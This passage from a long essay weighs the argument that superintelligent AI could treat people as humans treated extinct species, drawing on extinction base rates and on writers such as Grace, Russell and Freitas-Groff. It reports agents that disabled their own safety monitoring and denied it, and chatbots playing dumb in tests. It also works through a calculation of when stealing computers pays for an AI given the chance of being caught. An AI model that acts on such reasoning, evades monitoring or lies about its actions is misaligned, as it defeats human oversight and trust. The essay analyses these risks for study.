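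Ngo defends these predictions in *AGI safety from first principles*. Developers often train systems by rewarding them for reaching goals, and those goals can end up broader than intended. Human preferences are also too complicated for current training methods to pass on reliably. Ngo is most confident that much more intelligent AI will be developed, and least confident that it will pursue large-scale goals. Ngo also credits human success partly to "our relentless drive to survive and thrive", which an intelligent AI system could lack.

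Other versions of the argument are shorter. Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), writes that chimpanzees survive "only because we deign to allow it". He calls the danger the gorilla problem. Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, phrases the argument as advice, "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans."

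Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) compare people's prospects under superintelligent AI to what happened to horses. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that horse numbers fell by more than 80% after about 1910, once people had cars. The horses that remained were useful for something or had owners who loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could survive superintelligent AI only in the same two ways, and they expect neither to work.

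Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, repeated the warning several times in 2026. In August, after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped their human-built confines and caused real damage, he said that AI will be harder to control the smarter it gets (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). In October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). At a lecture evening in November, Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that the time left to make AI safe is shrinking fast (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

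### Losing control, losing resources and dying out

Some of these writers expect people to lose control, some expect them to lose the land and energy they live on, and some expect them to die out. Humans have imposed all three outcomes on animals, but usually on different species.

Humans drove the moa to extinction, but other species have survived human dominance with different losses. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, but they have no control over their lives, since people decide when they hatch, what they eat and when they die. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* distinguishes this kind of lasting subjection from extinction, and notes that farm animals suffer as a side effect of processes people find useful. Orangutans still live as they like in the forest that remains, but they have lost much of it to palm oil, which didn't require anyone to want them dead. *The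 extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, bases its argument on this kind of loss, in which humans destroy habitats while pursuing comfort, status and tasty food.

Most species that humans have pushed aside still exist, so losing control to AI would not necessarily mean that people die out. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that now that many people want to preserve wildlife, the species under most pressure tend to be those that people must give up a lot to preserve. By that reasoning, what happened to people after they lost control would depend on how much AI had to give up to leave them alone and how much it cared about doing so.

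### Elephants and moths

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* raises the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths, yet it is hard to say in what sense they dominate them. One reply is that elephants and moths hardly ever want the same thing, whereas AI Impacts describes dominance as humans usually getting their way when they and other animals want to use the same land differently. The reply is fair, but it makes the danger from AI depend on a conflict over something, so a difference in intelligence is not enough.

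If intelligence brings power only above the threshold for cumulative culture, humans are the only example, and one example can't show how much power greater intelligence would bring. Another rise in intelligence as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans might bring another leap in power. Or most of the benefit might come from being able to accumulate knowledge at all, which humans can already do.

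Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looks for an effect of intelligence on people's income and political success. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000–18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected politicians are only somewhat more intelligent than their voters. Grace doubts that people are too alike for intelligence to make much difference, because the best and worst chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, and every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds by ten. These ratings show that people differ widely in skill at chess, but they are a weaker guide to AI, which may exceed every human at most kinds of thinking at once, something no person has ever done.

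*Hinton吹哨了：AI已经有意识* (听雨, 2026) reports Hinton's question about on what grounds people expect to control something much more intelligent than themselves. It adds that nature and history offer almost no case of a more intelligent being under the lasting control of a less intelligent one. Among people such cases are common. Soviet biologists understood whales far better than the fisheries minister did, but the minister decided how many to kill. Money, contracts and the law let company owners give orders to engineers whose work they couldn't do themselves. Between species, examples are much rarer. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls the comparison of AI with humans and chimpanzees "pretty compelling" before questioning it.

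Neanderthals may be a closer parallel than chimpanzees. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of *Homo sapiens* spreading through Europe. Their brains were as large as ours, so if *Homo sapiens* displaced them, it did not need a large advantage in intelligence. But Neanderthals were already few and scattered, and some had children with the newcomers, which is why about 2% of the DNA of most people outside Africa is Neanderthal. The two groups also hunted the same animals and wanted the same shelters, whereas AI systems do not need food. A rival with the same needs could be more dangerous than a far more intelligent one with different needs.

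### What AI inherits from human culture

A more serious objection is that human power comes from culture rather than individual brains, which fits the extinctions of the last 50,000 years. Grace imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average modern American who can have drinks delivered from across the oceans. On this view, a machine with one person's intelligence but no society could achieve almost nothing, only what Grace calls "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

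A machine somewhat more intelligent than any person would still be far less capable than a whole society. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them.

The usual reply is that AI systems start with much of the knowledge that humans took thousands of years to collect, because developers train language models on a large part of what people have written. Hinton pointed out in 2023 that identical networks can also pool the adjustments each one makes to its connections, so every copy gains what any one of them learns, whereas people have to explain things to one another. In Henrich's model, small groups lose difficult skills because people copy them imperfectly. Copying a network exactly avoids that loss.

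The reply has two gaps. *Limits to Learning* notes that brains keep learning throughout life, while developers usually train an artificial network first and then run it without further learning. An agent built on such a network soon loses whatever it works out, unless someone retrains the network or the agent writes notes. The second gap is knowledge that nobody has written down. People pick up customs by living among others, and a factory contains a great deal of its builders' know-how that even its owner could not describe.

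Grace expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If so, the culture objection does not make AI much safer. The objection is still a reason to look beyond intelligence, because a person's power today depends more on having a job, money, rights and people who listen. AI systems do not have these automatically, and the income from their work goes to their owners. Most of their inventions are also put up for sale, so people with good AI tools gain power at the same time. Grace concludes that AI systems of roughly human ability would probably not take over quickly, though they might in the long run.

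### Technique, numbers, energy and institutions

People exterminated other species through better techniques, a growing population, rising demand for energy and land, and institutions that allowed or rewarded the damage. Only some of these factors apply to AI so far.

AI systems inherit human techniques and have begun to improve on them, though some techniques have more room for improvement than others. Grace points out that a fork is already about as good as it can be, and that chaotic weather limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however intelligent. A slightly better spear likewise adds little to a hunter's advantage over a mammoth. But in a conflict, each side gains by being better than its opponent, however skilled both already are, so a general who can always guess the enemy's next move may win every battle.

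The greatest difference from animals is in numbers. Large-brained species breed slowly, which has kept nearly all of them rare. Software copies in minutes. A rough calculation shows how many copies a developer could run. Training a network with N adjustable connections on D tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and producing one token takes about 2N. So in the time that training took, the same computers could produce

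6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

If D is 15 trillion and training took 90 days, the computers could produce 45 trillion tokens in another 90 days, or about 5.8 million a second. If each copy produces ten a second, which is faster than most people talk, 580,000 copies could work at once. Real systems run less efficiently, but even a tenth of that would be 58,000 copies working without rest. *AGI safety from first principles* predicts that such copying, and AI systems learning from one another, will matter a great deal once AI reaches human level.

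But copies need chips and electricity, which people own. Grace argues that how intelligent each AI system is matters less than the total amount of AI thinking and how much of it goes towards the systems' own aims. AI with slightly more total capability than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but AI with the capability of a million modern civilisations probably could.

Humans first needed land for food. An AI system does not eat, but Russell argues that it would come to need resources anyway. Whatever objective developers give it, it cannot achieve that objective if someone switches it off, and having more computers usually improves its chances. Almost any goal would therefore lead it to protect itself and acquire resources, even if no developer designed it to do so.

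Whether they follow in practice depends on the risk of getting caught. Imagine a system that cares only about finishing its task. With the computers it has, its chance of success is 95%, and with stolen ones it would be 99%, but people will shut it down if they notice the theft. If c is the chance that they notice, stealing pays only when

(1 − c) × 0.99 > 0.95

which means that c must be below about 4%. A clumsy system would do better to stay honest, while one that could hide its tracks would do better to steal, although both have the same goal. Grace makes a similar point about taking over the world, which would help with almost any goal in principle but is so difficult that for most goals it is not worth considering. Many systems may also have only short-term goals, for which long schemes are useless.

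Institutions give people their clearest advantage over the moa, because people write the laws that govern AI. They also decide which systems to build, which Carlsmith mentions as a weakness in comparing AI to an alien invasion, since "we get to build the aliens". People could squander this advantage if, for example, companies and armies gave AI systems more authority each year because their rivals were doing the same.

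Grace also tests the argument on corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do far more than any individual, so by similar reasoning they should have taken control from everyone else. They cause plenty of harm, but governments have mostly kept them within limits. This is only partly reassuring, because a corporation consists of people who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign, and a company staffed by AI would have fewer such people.

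### Whether AI can do without people

The most detailed criticism of the comparison with extinct species is in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Blake Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers. They accept that superintelligent AI might cause human extinction, but they think this is too unlikely to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They argue that public attention is limited, and that worrying about extinction would divert it from surveillance, disinformation and other harms that AI already causes.

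They start by denying that intelligence decides which species survive, and give the Devonian plants as a counterexample. They also reject the idea that species compete for the top place. Biologists mostly use "dominance" for relations between individuals of one species. Different species depend on one another in complicated ways and often evolve to cooperate.

According to Richards and colleagues, when one species does wipe out another, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsumption, or by altering the environment. They argue that AI can't currently do any of these to people:

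- AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, materials and chips. It could manage without them only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the building of data centres all ran automatically.
- AI cannot hunt people. It could kill many of them if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build such weapons and hand over control.
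- AI's effect on the climate is up to people, who decide how many data centres to build and how to power them.

Each step AI took towards independence would be a "checkpoint", a moment when people could see the danger growing and intervene. While it still needed people, a superintelligent system would presumably understand that and try to preserve them.

They say in passing that they know of no nonhuman species that exterminated a less intelligent one. Some have, if one counts animals that people introduced. In 1918 black rats got ashore from a grounded ship on Lord Howe Island, off Australia, and wiped out five kinds of bird and at least a dozen invertebrates. Rats are surely more intelligent than beetles and snails. Well-documented cases without human transport are hard to name, though fossils rarely show what killed the last members of a species. The Lord Howe rats lend little support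 to the second-species argument, because nothing suggests that their intelligence did the damage, and the snake on Guam was at least as destructive.

The list of three routes also leaves out disease, although a fungus has done more harm to amphibians than any predator has. This matters because a pathogen, unlike an army of robots, would not require an automated economy. Someone would still have to make and release it, which would give people another chance to intervene.

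At the end of 2026, AI still depends on people as Richards and colleagues describe, but less so for work that can be done at a computer. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent still fell short on most projects, but its success rate was about 16 times the best rate in October 2025.

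None of those projects involves mining copper or repairing power lines. Richards and colleagues predicted that robotics would lag behind software, and it has. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, but most of them repeat set movements in factories designed around them. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but people clean and repair them. The gap may narrow, since engineers now train robots with the same kinds of models that process language and images. Chip production would be harder to automate, because a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts.

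Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI's dependence on people to end. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the example of chess, where a person and a computer together now play worse than the computer alone. They argue that there is almost nothing for which happy, healthy, free people are the most efficient option. This is plausible for an AI that already has something better to replace people with. But unlike a chess program, an AI replacing people would have to do physical work such as copper mining, and building the replacement would take years of physical work that people could see.

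An AI's dependence on people would also protect them less than it might seem. Richards and colleagues compare AI's need for people to people's need for oxygen-producing plants. Yet people know they need plants and have still cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age. They kept the plants they found useful and replaced many of the others. An AI that needed workers might likewise keep some people under its direction and have no reason to preserve the rest or leave anyone free. Dependence is therefore a good argument against early extinction but a poor one against loss of control, because people could go on mining and doing repairs for a system they no longer governed.

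The checkpoints also help only if people notice problems in time and act on them. By October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal, and the government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring, and one of the agents then denied it. The direct damage in Australia was minor and none of these incidents resembles a takeover, but three months is a long delay for a warning system.

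### Evolved and trained motives

People were mostly indifferent to the animals they wiped out because natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants. Caring for children, relatives and allies helped them do that, but caring about moa gave little advantage. The concern many people now feel for whales is probably a by-product of feelings that evolved for other purposes.

AI systems acquire their motives differently from humans, whom no one bred to serve other species. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives it knowledge without making it particularly helpful. People or other models then grade its answers, and the developers adjust the network to make highly graded behaviour more likely. In doing so, they select for service to people, as far as the graders can recognise it.

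Domestic animals are a closer match. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* mentions dogs as a hopeful exception to the human record, because people formed a partnership with them. Deliberate selection can apparently produce friendliness quite fast. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in which he bred only the tamest silver foxes. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were eager for human company, whimpering for attention and licking people's hands, and after thirty or so generations most were.

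The same post cites Africa's surviving megafauna as a reason for hope. That comparison is less encouraging than the post suggests, because those animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt to humans, and AI is improving much faster than people can evolve. People could adapt only by learning and changing their institutions.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a gloomier lesson from evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, but humans acquired a liking for sex and sweet food, and many now use contraception and drink diet soda. Similarly, an AI that developers reward for helpfulness might acquire some other drive that went along with helpfulness during training. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Greenberg (2025) discusses this comparison with Soares, including the idea that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them piece by piece. Yudkowsky and Soares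 predict in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It, that such an AI would use up everything within reach, leaving no room for people or any other civilisation.

Grace is more optimistic about how closely training can match its target. Models that learn to draw human faces from examples almost never leave out the nose, and a model might learn human values about as well. People also disagree about values, so an AI whose values were slightly off might be no worse than a stranger with power. This argument is reasonable if the errors are small and random, but less reassuring if an AI knows what its graders want and behaves well only while they are watching.

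Foxes presumably could not fake tameness to improve their chances of being bred. In the interview that 听雨 reports, Hinton cites a paper in which a chatbot asked researchers whether they were testing it, and he says that chatbots tend to play dumb in tests. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's cases show that training is imperfect even without deception. OpenAI suggested that the agents that weakened their own monitoring may simply have been too persistent in carrying out their tasks, but it had no explanation it found satisfactory.

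Hinton proposes giving AI something like a mother's instincts. A baby is a rare case of a less intelligent being getting a more intelligent one to do what it needs. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that cognitive scientists dispute the proposal. Maternal care shows that a powerful creature can put a weak one first, but it evolved because babies carry their mothers' genes. Even then, it can be misdirected, as when a reed warbler feeds a young cuckoo that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest.

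Greater intelligence would not by itself give an AI the right motives. Russell's example is a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The history of whaling fits this thesis, since humans with the same brains first hunted whales nearly to extinction and then protected them. The thesis also means that intelligence alone would not make AI hostile.

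### What the argument needs besides the human record

Intelligence was probably necessary for human dominance, but it took culture, large populations and energy to turn it into power over other species. A group with much greater capability can usually impose its will on a weaker one. Applying this to AI requires showing that AI systems would have that capability as a group, including chips, electricity and access to machinery. No test of a single model can establish this. Better evidence would come from studies of how long data centres and chip factories could run without people, and from drills to see whether operators can shut a system down.

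Whether people will build much more intelligent AI is a question for AI research, and past extinctions, such as the mammoth's, are not evidence either way. The rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index make such AI more plausible.

The claims about goals need the most support. Agents that exceed their instructions show that training does not reliably keep them within bounds, but not that they have plans lasting beyond the task. Stronger evidence would be a system that kept pursuing the same unintended aim across unrelated tasks, especially when it had no sign that anyone was watching. To find such evidence, researchers would need tests that the system could not tell from ordinary work, or ways to read its aims from the network itself. Similar tests could count in AI's favour if systems kept serving people when they had both the means and a reason to stop.

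To cause human extinction, AI would also have to be able to do without people, and it would have to either want them dead or want something they need and care too little to leave them enough of it. If it could take control but still needed human workers, people would be more like farm horses in 1900, which were kept for their labor, than like the moa, which people hunted to extinction.

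## What odds the extinction record gives

Some writers have tried to use what humans did to other species to estimate the probability that AI will do the same to people. Their method, reference-class forecasting, starts from the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases (the reference class). If 30 of the last 100 kitchen renovations in a town ran over budget, 30% is a sensible first estimate for the next one. Knowing that the builder is unreliable would then raise the estimate.

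The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the business scholar Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that this "outside view" usually gives more realistic estimates than reasoning from the details of the case. It works best when there are many past cases and the new one clearly belongs with them. Superhuman AI has no such set of cases, so each side of an argument can pick the class that suits it, which forecasters call reference-class tennis.

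### An estimate from newly capable species

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, made probably the most thorough attempt to estimate these odds. The essay won a second prize in a contest that Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, ran to have its views on AI challenged. For one of his reference classes, the arrival of a species much more capable than those already there, Freitas-Groff uses the share of other species that die out as a result.

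Freitas-Groff starts with four figures for humans. The essay also divides each figure by the number of living great apes or primates, because other great apes and primates are fairly intelligent too but, as far as Freitas-Groff knows, have not caused extinctions.

| Losses counted | Humans | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
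| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34.1% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected for the next 100 years | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The divisors are the numbers of great apes (8 species or 4 genera) and primates (450 species or 72 genera). Freitas-Groff also considered introduced mammals, which bring new abilities to a place even if they are not more intelligent overall. Each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, but introduced herbivores did not raise it.

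These figures cover thousands of years, but Freitas-Groff wanted to estimate the risk in the first fifty years of superhuman AI. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would need as long as humans did, and so would exterminate almost nothing in fifty years. He gave the other half to the assumption that destruction is proportional to computation, in which case AI could destroy as much in fifty years as humans have in their whole history. For the first ten years, he estimated a 24.7% chance that AI would have done as much computing as all human brains had by the time the megafauna died out. That reduces the 67% in the table to about 17%.

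The fifty-year estimates run from 0 to 67%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524%. (A more detailed part of the same document gives 8.24% and 0.907%.) The two means differ so much because one high estimate can dominate an arithmetic mean, while a few tiny ones pull a geometric mean far down. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50% and 0.11% is about 25%. For the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff converts the two estimates to odds, 1 and 0.0011, and takes the square root of their product, which gives odds of 0.033, or a probability of about 3%.

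The weights also involve judgement. Freitas-Groff started with equal weights, reduced them for estimates that nearly duplicate one another, and sometimes raised them for those that seemed most convincing.

Dividing by the number of great ape species is the weakest step, because that number has nothing to do with how likely AI is to resemble humans. Dividing by eight amounts to assuming a one-in-eight chance that AI will resemble humans and a seven-in-eight chance that it will resemble gorillas, chimpanzees or orangutans. In 2017 biologists recognised the Tapanuli orangutan as a separate species, which raised the count from seven to eight. That change alone would have lowered the estimate for megafauna species from 7.1% to 6.3%.

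### Resources captured

The essay separately estimates the share of resources that a newly capable species takes from others. By its figures, people use about half of all land, or 15% of the Earth's surface, but they and their domestic animals make up 4% of the weight of all animals and 0.016% of the weight of all life. After the same divisions and adjustments for time, the estimates have an arithmetic mean of 5.99% over fifty years and a geometric mean of 0.0141%.

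Freitas-Groff also mistakenly counts the 69% average decline in the Living Planet Index as a share of resources captured. The index does not measure the share of animals lost, let alone of resources. A better measure would be HANPP, the share of plant growth that people appropriate, which is about 25%.

The essay combines this class with several others. Known threats such as asteroids and engineered diseases give an average extinction risk of 0.005% over fifty years, while defects in consumer products, a much looser comparison, give 2.3%. Overall, the average chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 is between 0.03% and 4%, depending on the type of mean used. The average share of human resources that AI would control is 16–26%.

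However, the estimate is of AI's share of resources, not the probability of disaster. A figure of 20% could mean that AI will certainly run a fifth of the economy, or that there is a one-in-five chance it will run everything. In an online forum discussion of the essay, Freitas-Groff added that people might still decide what AI does with these resources. The estimate is therefore better evidence that AI will be very important than that people will lose control.

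### What past exterminators had in common

Steinhardt (2022), in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, looked for the causes of past extinctions instead of averaging their results. Predators seldom exterminate their prey unless they have other food and are new to the area, so that the prey have evolved no defences against them. Diseases seldom exterminate a host species unless they can survive in another. Humans entered new territory and ate a varied diet, and they could also coordinate and make tools.

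Steinhardt argues that AI shares several of these dangerous properties, since it can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and learn to coordinate. He bases his starting estimate on human history, in which events that killed at least 10% of the world's population within a decade have occurred at a rate of about 0.2% a year. That gives about a 5% chance over 25 years. Steinhardt expects AI to add another 10 percentage points, a figure based on his personal judgement rather than a historical rate.

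Steinhardt leaves open whether more intelligent species often exterminate less intelligent ones. The closest evidence he could find was the study by Dembitzer and colleagues, which compared the brains of possible victims, not those of the species that might have killed them.

### Choosing the denominator

The share of species that humans have wiped out depends heavily on which species one counts.

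| Species counted | Number lost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All known species, since 1500 | 882 of about 2 million | 0.04% |
| Mammals, since 1500 | 96 of about 6,150 | 1.6% |
| Mammals, last 126,000 years | 351 of 6,065 | 5.8% |
| Plant-eating mammals of a tonne or more | 46 of 57 | 81% |

The top figure is certainly too low, because nobody has assessed most species. The range is still enormous, and it is easy to confuse one row with another. Steinhardt writes that around 34% of all mammals died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. Freitas-Groff gives nearly the same percentage, but only for large and medium-sized mammals. The losses that Andermann and colleagues counted come to about 6% of all mammals over a longer period.

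Humans do not fit neatly into any row. They are large and breed slowly, like the animals that suffered most. But they number more than eight billion, live on every continent and can eat almost anything, which ought to make them hard to exterminate. Large numbers do not guarantee survival, though. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in 1914.

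The odds of extinction also varied by region. Freitas-Groff estimates that megafauna were several times as likely to die out in the Americas and Australia, which people reached suddenly, as in Africa and Eurasia. The essay compares this with the worry that AI might improve too fast for people to adapt. If the comparison is right, how fast AI improves matters as well as how capable it becomes.

### Neanderthals and other hominins

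In the forum discussion, a reader suggested that other hominins are a better comparison than mammoths or lions, because they lived much as *Homo sapiens* did and people may compete with AI for resources more than elephants competed with people. Freitas-Groff agreed that the comparison was interesting but found the base rate too unclear to include. Of about 18 species in the genus *Homo*, perhaps one, the Neanderthals, died out because of *Homo sapiens*, not counting species that disappeared through interbreeding. That rate would be 5.6%, close to the essay's other averages.

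But 18 is the wrong denominator, because many of those species had vanished before *Homo sapiens* existed. *Homo sapiens* probably overlapped with Neanderthals, Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* and perhaps *Homo luzonensis*, a small hominin from the Philippines, all of which are now extinct. The rate is 25% if *Homo sapiens* was responsible for only one of these four extinctions and 100% if it was responsible for all of them.

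The causes are uncertain in every case. On Flores, for example, the climate became drier about 61,000 years ago, and the small elephant relatives that *Homo floresiensis* hunted declined. Archaeology Magazine's *Drought May Have Triggered “Hobbit” Extinction* reports that researchers suggest the hominins followed their prey towards the coast, where they may have had to compete with modern humans.

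There is far more evidence about Neanderthals. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) sorts the explanations into small populations, environmental change, competition and interbreeding, and notes that several could be true at once. Its model shows that interbreeding could have been enough on its own. If small numbers of *Homo sapiens* kept joining Neanderthal groups, Neanderthal genes could have almost disappeared in 10,000–30,000 years, even with no violence and no difference in ability. As a rough illustration, suppose newcomers replaced 1% of a group's genes in each 25-year generation. After 400 generations, or 10,000 years, about 2% of the original genes would remain (0.99⁴⁰⁰).

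Recent DNA evidence does not fit this model well. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, studied 27 Neanderthals from Belgium and France. Geneticists have DNA from the cell nucleus of 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and none had a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor. By contrast, all 13 sequenced *Homo sapiens* who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago carried Neanderthal DNA, and four had Neanderthal ancestors only 4–10 generations back. If *Homo sapiens* had been joining Neanderthal groups for thousands of years, the DNA of the last Neanderthals should show it. However, the sample is small, and children of mixed couples may have grown up mostly among *Homo sapiens*.

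Judging by the same DNA, genetic decline was probably not the main cause of the Neanderthals' extinction. They had low genetic diversity, and some in Siberia had closely related parents, but Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no sign of recent inbreeding in a well-preserved genome from Belgium. Harmful mutations had not built up over time either. A small population could still disappear after a few bad winters, but it is unclear how small the Neanderthal population was. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* cites estimates for Europe ranging from 5,000 to 150,000.

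Freitas-Groff relied on *Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change*, by Raia, Mondanaro and colleagues (2020). They found that just before dying out, Neanderthals and two older species lost much of the range of climates they could live in. They concluded that climate was the main cause, but that competition with *Homo sapiens* probably made things worse for Neanderthals. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* suggests that Neanderthal groups became cut off from one another and from better land, and that *Homo sapiens* may have kept them out of the best places.

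But Neanderthals had survived several earlier ice ages, and they vanished within a few thousand years of *Homo sapiens* spreading through Europe. *Homo sapiens* therefore probably contributed, most likely by putting more pressure on a population that was already small and scattered. People today are neither few nor scattered, and they cannot interbreed with AI, so even the closest comparison differs from the AI case in two of the factors that may have mattered most.

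### A thousand species but one arrival

Suppose an intelligent species reaches a continent with 1,000 other species and 100 of them die out. The extinction rate is 10%, and if each species were an independent trial, like a draw from an urn, the margin of error would be plus or minus about two percentage points. That looks like a precise estimate of what the next intelligent species would do.

It isn't, because all 100 losses follow from one arrival. They would be just as compatible with a world in which every intelligent species destroys about a tenth of the others as with one in which most destroy none and a few destroy a great many. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

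effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of species and ρ is the correlation between their fates. If ρ is 0, the 1,000 species count as 1,000 trials. If ρ is only 0.1, they count as about 10, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. *Homo sapiens* did reach different continents at different times, but these were still arrivals of the same species. They say a good deal about what humans do in new places and very little about what a different kind of newcomer would do.

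One case leaves the answer at the mercy of the starting assumptions. Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula to estimate risks from past inventions:

estimated chance = (k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of cases and k is the number that ended in catastrophe. Nine kinds of threatening invention with no human extinction give 0.5/10, or 5%. Applied to humans as the only case of a species with cumulative culture, the formula gives 1.5/2, or a 75% chance that the next such arrival would cause mass extinction, with a 95% range from 15% to nearly 100%. Adding the other seven great apes as harmless cases lowers the estimate to 17%, and adding all the other primates lowers it to 0.3%. The fossils are the same in all three calculations.

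The same problem affects forecasts about large numbers of AI systems. If each of 1,000 systems had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If the systems were identical copies that all failed in the same circumstances, that chance would stay close to 0.1%. Freitas-Groff found that treating AI systems as independent raised the estimated risk by a factor of 10 to 100, but called the assumption unrealistic.

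### What survivors can see

Humans' survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because only species that survive can look back on their record. Suppose that on each of 1,000 planets an intelligent species meets a dangerous rival, and that 900 of these species are wiped out. The 100 survivors would all see that nothing had ever exterminated them, just as they would if the rivals had been harmless. The same problem affects Freitas-Groff's estimates from past inventions, since nobody would be here to count an invention that had killed everyone.

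The need for a surviving observer matters much less for the ecological record, because people are studying other species. Mammoths left bones that people can examine even though no mammoths survived. Some extinct species left no known fossils, but that is an ordinary gap in the data.

The extinction record also has a subtler bias, because only a species with cumulative culture can compile one, and such a species is likely to have displaced its rivals. Humans would therefore tend to find that they had displaced theirs even if intelligence usually gave a species little power over others.

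### From a starting estimate to evidence about AI

A starting estimate is still useful. Humans have driven many species extinct, so it is hard to dismiss extinction by a more capable newcomer as fantasy. But most species have survived humans so far, so the record gives no good reason to treat human extinction as nearly certain. Freitas-Groff points out that only the megafauna figures give a risk well above 50%, so anyone who starts that high has to explain why people resemble megafauna more than other animals. A few percent is a reasonable start, but the record does not clearly favour it over half a percent or 20%.

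Evidence about AI can quickly outweigh such differences. Suppose one person starts at 5% and another at 0.5%. A finding that is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't should move the first to about 34% and the second to about 5%. Three such findings would move them to about 98% and 83%. A reassuring finding of equal strength would take the first person from 5% down to about 0.5%.

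However, the findings have to be independent. Three incidents caused by the same flaw in one company's agents are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, just as a hundred extinctions on one continent are closer to one case than to a hundred.

Freitas-Groff has no firm view on whether the species figures are too high or too low for AI. They could be too low if AI becomes far more intelligent than any animal, or too high because people design it. Tests of how well developers control what their systems do could settle which of these matters more, but more fossils would not.

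## Whether AI would add to human damage to nature

Even under human control, AI could harm nature by helping people do more of what they already do. Past rises in human capability often increased damage to nature, and several ecological writers expect AI to do the same.

In a 2023 essay for Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, the energy writer Richard Heinberg calls AI "a significant accelerator of everything we humans are already doing". He lists money, metal weapons, communication tools and fossil fuels as earlier accelerators, and considers fossil fuels the most harmful. His *Are We Too Smart for Our Own Good?* (2025) discusses the biologist Ernst Mayr's suggestion that high intelligence may be a lethal mutation. Heinberg argues that most environmental problems come from exceeding limits, so the remedy is to want less, and cleverness helps only slightly.

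Steady-state economists, who want to stop the economy growing beyond what nature can support, make a similar case. Rollo, in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, credits human dominance largely to intelligence but blames the damage to nature mainly on the pursuit of growth for its own sake. Rollo sees the race to build AI as the extreme form of that pursuit. The physicist Hansson, in *Is our embrace of AI naïve*, argues that people have known for decades how to stop climate change, but the search for quick profits, which AI makes worse, keeps them from doing it.

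If AI speeds up everything people do, it will speed up conservation too, so the argument that it would add to the damage needs a reason why destructive uses would gain more. The best reason is probably money, since a company can usually earn more by clearing a forest than by protecting it, and can therefore spend more on AI.

### Electricity, water, land and metals

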